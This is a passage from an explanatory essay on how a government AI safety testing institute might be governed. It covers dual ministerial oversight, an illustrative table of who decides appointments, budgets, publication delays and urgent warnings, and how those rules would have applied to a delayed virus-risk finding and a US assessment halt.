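An institute that answers to a legislature may still have several superiors. Abdul El-Sayed, a newly elected Democratic senator from Michigan, has proposed an independent AI safety agency. But Lau and colleagues relayed that in November, incoming House committee leaders were already lobbying against a special panel on AI because they wanted to protect their own areas. A new agency might therefore answer to half a dozen committees instead of two departments. The British law avoids this by naming one committee.

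An institute can have a right to publish without being independent. *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, an AP report on the center that Independent en Español carried in Spanish, compares AI with cars. Government researchers crash cars into walls and share the data with the public, although their agency is part of the Department of Transportation.

### A responsibility table for two ministries

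The invented institute from the earlier examples answers to a digital minister who favours openness and a security minister who favours secrecy. In the table below, the digital minister is the lead superior and the security minister has a few specific powers. The arrangement also borrows a timetable from the investment committee and a role for parliament from the budget office. The numbers are illustrative.

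| Matter | Who decides | What the security minister can do | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appointing and dismissing the head | Digital minister, for one five-year term | Give an opinion within 10 days | A parliamentary committee receives written reasons for any dismissal |
| Budget | Digital minister | Pay for classified tests, but only through the digital ministry | The yearly accounts show these payments |
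| Instructions, including what to test | Digital minister sets the yearly plan; the head chooses the methods | Claim up to a fifth of testing time | Both ministers give instructions in writing |
| Publication | Head, within 30 days of finishing a test | Delay a report by 14 days, and once more if the Prime Minister also signs | The committee receives a copy of each signed delay |
| Answering to parliament | Digital minister | Appear as well, to explain any delay or test the minister ordered | Both appear at the same hearing |
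| Urgent dangerous finding | Head warns both ministers, the developer and any agency that can reduce the harm, within 24 hours | Limit who receives the technical details, but not stop the warning | The head logs who received the warning and when |
| Deadlock | Prime Minister, within three working days of a request from either minister | Ask the Prime Minister to decide | If no decision comes, conclusions go out and dangerous details stay secret |

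Under these rules, the virus finding that once stayed unpublished for four months would reach both ministers, the company and the public health agency within a day. The report would be due on day 30. If the security minister delayed it and the Prime Minister agreed to a second delay, it would come out on day 58.

The company might still release the model, because the institute has no power to stop it. But the company could not later claim ignorance, and the health agency would have had weeks to prepare. If parliament asked why the public had to wait until day 58, the committee would already have the two signed decisions to delay. The digital minister would answer for the test, while the security minister and the Prime Minister would answer for the delay.

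The ministers might also disagree about what the report should contain. For example, the security minister may believe that even a one-page summary would tell attackers which model to use. The Prime Minister then has three working days to decide. If no answer comes, the head publishes the conclusion without the method, because a government can release a missing detail later but cannot take back instructions for growing a virus.

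A requirement to warn within a day will produce some false alarms, because an alarming result may turn out days later to come from a fault in the test. The one-day period could instead begin only when a second evaluator has repeated the result. That would reduce false alarms, but a nervous institute head could put off the second test. A limit of, say, 72 hours for repeating the result would keep the delay short.

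In the American case, Commerce would be the lead and the national cyber director the second superior. Under the table's rules, someone would have had to sign the June halt, and each delay would have been limited to 28 days. The order reportedly covered model assessments in general, so the cyber director would have had to sign a separate delay for every report. Trump could still have overruled everyone, but he would have had to do so in his own name.

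The arrangement won't work if the institute's superiors can drop it unnoticed. Courts will rarely enforce an agreement between two ministries, and a new minister may not feel bound by a predecessor's signature. Publishing the agreement and notifying the committee of every change would at least make a breach visible. Putting the same table into a law would make it harder to change, but the ministries would probably want to correct several of its numbers after a year of use. One compromise is to put the right to warn, the right to publish and the list of who decides into the law, and leave the deadlines to a published agreement.
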